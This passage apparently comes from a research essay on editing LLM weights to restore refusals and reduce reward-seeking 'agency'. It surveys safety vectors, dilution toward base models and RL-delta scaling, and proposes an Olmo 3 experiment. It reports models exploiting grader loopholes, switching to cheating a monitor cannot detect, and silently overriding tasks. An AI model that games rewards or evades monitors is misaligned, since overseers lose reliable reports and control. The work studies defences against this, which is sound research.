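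Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 87% to 98%, but its IFEval score fell from 81.7 to 35.0 and its score on the BBH reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0. When they added only the selected part of that weight change to the original model, the resulting model also refused 98% of harmful requests, and its other scores were as good as the original model's.

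Ponkshe and colleagues found no safety subspace, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they searched among the strongest directions of the weight changes, while LSSF selects directions by how the model responds to harmful requests. LSSF also starts from a weight change made to affect safety, not from the full weight change from post-training. The main tests count refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, so some of the improvement could be general caution. The model probably wasn't refusing ordinary instructions, though, because its IFEval score was high.

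### Strengthening a refusal signal

Instead of adding a safety vector, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, use the refusal direction in a model's activations. Their method, SPECTRA, takes this direction from the original chat model and uses it to edit one layer of the fine-tuned model. If h is an output of that layer before the edit, the new output is

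h′ = h + s × (rᵀΠh) × r

where r is the refusal direction and s is a small constant. Π keeps only the part of the output in the directions that are most active on harmful requests. The term rᵀΠh then measures how far that part already points toward refusal. The edit therefore amplifies a refusal signal when the input looks harmful and does little when it doesn't.

The largest improvement was in a version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned on finance, which answered 71.8% of harmful finance requests before the edit and 7.0% after it. The success rate of GCG, an attack that adds computer-optimised text to a request, fell from 66% to 1%. SPECTRA did much less for a finance version of Llama-2. GCG's success rate there fell only from 62% to 47%, and the success rates of two other attacks did not change.

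Chhabra and colleagues also checked for over-refusal, using 1,000 harmless everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The refusal rate rose by 0.2 percentage points on average, and by 1.3 points in the finance version of Gemma. Earlier methods they tested raised it by 7.5 to 94 points. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, would have been a harder test.

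### Diluting first and restoring refusals afterwards

These methods suggest a plan in two steps. A developer would dilute the model until its agency was low enough, then add a safety vector:

new weights = base + α × (post-trained − base) + γ × safety vector

The second step plausibly wouldn't bring the agency back. RESTA's vector is the difference between a chat model and a copy that answers harmful questions, so if both are equally inclined to pursue goals, that inclination cancels in the subtraction.

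Whether the vector would restore enough refusal is less clear. In the earlier example where refusals fade first, the refusal margin is −2 when agency ends at α = 0.25, so the safety vector would have to raise the margin by more than 2. SPECTRA is also limited because its boost is proportional to the signal already present. If dilution reduces the refusal signal to a tenth of its original size, the boost shrinks by the same factor unless the developer increases s.

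The published repairs are also easier than repairing a model diluted toward its base. RESTA, LSSF and SPECTRA all start from a chat model after further fine-tuning, which still has its whole original post-training delta beneath the new changes. In one fine-tuned Llama-2 model, Chhabra and colleagues found that the signal along the refusal direction had weakened by roughly a quarter, almost entirely because of changed activations from earlier layers. SPECTRA compensated for this at a later layer but didn't repair the earlier ones. A heavily diluted model might have lost much more, including some of its ability to recognise a harmful request.

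Restored refusals may also be narrower than the original ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues translated their harmful questions into Vietnamese and tested the models they had fully fine-tuned on Chinese and English instructions. Adding the safety vector reversed about 79% of the increase in unsafe answers to the English questions but only 61% for the Vietnamese ones.

Two models can also refuse harmful requests for different reasons. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares ways of teaching the same models to refuse. One version of Gemma-2-9B was trained on plain supervised examples, and another on examples that included reasoning. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 44.2% of the time against the first version and 38.6% against the second. But on a test of over-refusal, the first refused 36.0% of harmless requests and the second refused 0.8%. A developer who checks only whether refusals have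 returned could therefore replace a model that judges requests well with one that refuses anything suspicious.

Honesty and staying within instructions would need their own vectors, because a refusal vector isn't designed to restore them. A developer with the original safety data could instead retrain the diluted model on that data. This would take more computation but could restore all of these dispositions, and safety vectors are mainly useful to people who don't have the data.

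### Scaling the reinforcement-learning stage alone

If agency comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a developer may not need to weaken refusals in the first place. Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, another open family from the Allen Institute for AI, both come with checkpoints from successive stages. When reinforcement learning is the last stage, anyone can scale it with a coefficient c:

new weights = weights before RL + c × (finished weights − weights before RL)

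This is an average of two models that the developers trained, so it avoids the problem of removing a middle training stage while keeping a later one that was built on it.

Olmo 3's Think models suggest that removing only the reinforcement learning would make a model refuse slightly fewer unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench, but that it would remain far safer than the base. Latif and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning, the 7B version gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of SORRY-Bench requests and 13.8% of AILuminate requests. Preference optimisation raised both rates, and reinforcement learning then lowered the SORRY-Bench rate, leaving the finished model at 7.6% and 15.3%.

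Other models also seem to learn most of their refusals early. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares checkpoints from several families and reports that base models almost never refused, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. The method would remove more safety training from a model like Beam, whose developers also taught safety during reinforcement learning.

Unwanted habits can also come from training stages other than reinforcement learning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests whether models do a task as given or silently override it. On its safety-related tasks, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 was faithful 90.9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning but only 36.3% of the time after preference optimisation. Silent overrides rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Scaling back reinforcement learning would leave this habit in place. Scaling back preference optimisation might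 remove it, but the model could be overriding safety tasks to avoid harm, so the change might make it more obedient without making it safer.

Researchers have done arithmetic with weight changes from reinforcement learning, but for other purposes. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) subtracts the weights of a model trained on supervised examples from those of a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same data. Adding the difference to other models is meant to improve their reasoning, and subtracting it suppresses their chains of thought. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) recombines weight changes from different points in a single reinforcement-learning run. A recombined Olmo model scored 83.7% on a coding test, compared with 82.8% for the run's best checkpoint. So weights near a run's path can work at least as well as the checkpoints on it.

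No one seems to have published a test that measures both refusal and agency after subtracting a reinforcement-learning delta. The closest evidence is still Alparslan and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3's original checkpoints, which didn't use averaged weights.

### The shape of reinforcement-learning updates

Separate scaling would be easier to trust if reinforcement learning changed a distinct set of weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, which they group together, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged. For Tulu 3's preference stage, the figure was 81.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter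 one. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

Rounding may account for some of this, because the models store their weights to only two or three significant digits, so very small changes disappear. But the weights that changed seem to be the ones that matter. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training and let only those weights change, the result was nearly identical to the original trained model and performed at least as well.

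How much the weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on the use of rewards. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one case, while preference optimisation on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Ren and colleagues also found that training on a model's own answers moves its weights less. A small weight change therefore doesn't indicate whether a training stage taught agency.

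These small subnetworks don't make agency easy to find or remove. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all layers, and supervised fine-tuning had probably changed most of them too. If reinforcement learning changes 20% of the weights, and supervised fine-tuning independently changes 90%, then about nine out of ten weights changed by reinforcement learning were also changed by supervised fine-tuning. Resetting those weights to their base values would undo both changes. To subtract one change and keep the other, a developer needs the checkpoint from between the two stages.

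Different kinds of training also tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues compared direct preference optimisation with a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME, starting from the same model. PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that preference optimisation changed, compared with the 23.0% expected by chance. So if one stage teaches refusal and another teaches reward-seeking, they may well change many of the same weights, even if in different directions.

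Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, used separate coefficients to scale the weight changes from supervised training and reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with each method. The supervised change was about 30 times larger. They then searched for the two coefficients that made the combined model's answers most consistent and fluent. On mathematics problems, the combined model matched or beat models trained with both methods. The search took about 20 hours of GPU time, compared with more than 600 for training.

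The two changes have opposite signs in 44.9% of the weights, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a severe conflict. But two unrelated changes would have opposite signs about half the time, so a better reading is that these changes are close to independent. That is encouraging for a developer who wants to scale them separately, but it doesn't establish that their effects on behaviour are independent. The experiment also involved mathematics and question answering, not refusal or agency.

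### Controlling agency during training

Another possibility is to stop reinforcement learning from teaching the unwanted behaviour. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They compared the main direction of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80, using a similarity score where 1 means the same direction. The average score was about 0.8 in a run without cheating and about 0.2 lower in a run where the model learned to cheat. In some layers of the cheating run, it fell below 0.1.

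The method first trains the model for a few supervised steps on clean data and records the main directions in which the weights move. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that pushes outputs in those directions. Under ordinary training, the model used the loophole to earn about 90% of the available reward within roughly 50 steps. By the end of two passes through the data, its score on problems without the loophole had fallen from a peak of 0.505 to zero. With updates restricted to five directions, the score was still 0.529.

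Deng and colleagues didn't test applying the same filter to a finished model, which would mean keeping the trusted part of its reinforcement-learning delta and discarding the rest. This might not work. During training, the model can respond to the restriction by finding an honest way to improve, whereas filtering afterwards only removes part of a solution it has already learned. The change of direction might also result from learning to cheat rather than cause it. Deng and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it covers one small model.

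*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a training method meant to confine reward hacking to a removable part of the model. The method creates this separation during training, whereas selective dilution has to look for it afterwards. The resulting model cheated less than models trained with any of the other methods tested, and it still improved at the intended task. When training instead penalised or filtered out the cheating that a monitor detected, models switched almost entirely to cheating the monitor couldn't detect.

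Developers can also leave the weights alone and steer activations. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) report that steering significantly reduced reward hacking in realistic settings, including tool use and long contexts, with little damage to capability. Directions they found in coding tasks also worked in other domains. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers a possible reason that such directions are reliable. For each of three concepts, the model's directions before and after reinforcement learning had a similarity of at least 0.99, even when the model had learned to cheat. If reinforcement learning leaves a model's concepts in place and mainly changes how it acts on them, a developer could find a direction for cheating in an earlier checkpoint and use it to monitor or steer the finished model.

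### An experiment that would decide the matter

Olmo 3 7B Think has the checkpoints that a direct test needs. With W₀ to W₃ standing for the base model and the three later checkpoints, as before, researchers could give each stage its own coefficient:

new weights = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₁) + c(W₃ − W₂)

Five values for each coefficient would produce 125 models, but most of the useful comparisons lie along three lines.

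| Coefficients | Question |
|---|---|
| a, b and c fall together from 1 to 0 | Does ordinary dilution remove agency before refusal? |
| a and b stay at 1; c falls from 1 to 0 | Does scaling reinforcement learning alone do better? |
| c stays at 1; a and b fall together from 1 to 0 | Does agency survive without the earlier stages? |

Every model should receive the same prompt format, and the steps should be smallest near the finished model, perhaps 0.02 between 1 and 0.9. The same applies to any repeat of the earlier sweeps.

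The public Olmo 3 run may be a poor source of agency, since instrumental reasoning was rarer by the end of it. Researchers could create a clearer case by starting from the checkpoint after preference optimisation, W₂, and running reinforcement learning twice on the same coding tasks, once with a grader that the model can cheat and once with a secure one. The first run would produce a delta known to contain reward-seeking, and the second a model with similar skills that hadn't learned to cheat. Both runs could then be repeated with some safety tasks included, to see what happens when reinforcement learning also teaches refusal.

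Each mixture would need four kinds of measurement:

- **Refusal:** the share of harmful requests that the model declines, according to a judge who reads the answers, along with the refusal margin. With 1,000 requests, a rise in unsafe answers from 4% to 6% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.
- **Over-refusal:** the share of harmless requests that the model declines, including ones that sound dangerous.
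- **Agency:** how often the model breaks a promise, exceeds its instructions during a long task or tries to cheat the grader, whether or not it succeeds.
- **Capability:** accuracy on mathematics, coding and ordinary instructions, and success on long tasks with a secure grader.

The capability tests are necessary because some mixtures may be broken, and a broken model might never cheat just because it can't do much. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) averages the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with its coding version. The base model solved 63.4% of the problems on a programming test and the coding version solved 68.8%, but a mixture with 40% of the change between them solved only 18.2%.

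Researchers should also add random weight changes of the same size as the ones they remove. If the random changes reduce cheating just as much, the effect comes from general damage. Researchers should choose coefficients using one set of agency tests and report results on another, so that they don't select a model whose remaining agency the first set doesn't detect.

The most useful comparison is with the model trained on the secure grader. Dilution would succeed if some mixture on the first line cheated no more often than that model, stayed within about two percentage points of the finished model on refusal and over-refusal, and kept most of the finished model's capability. If only the second line contained such a mixture, developers should scale back reinforcement learning without mixing in the base model. If refusals and cheating decreased together at every combination of coefficients,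 the two dispositions would probably depend on the same weight changes, and developers would have to separate them during training.
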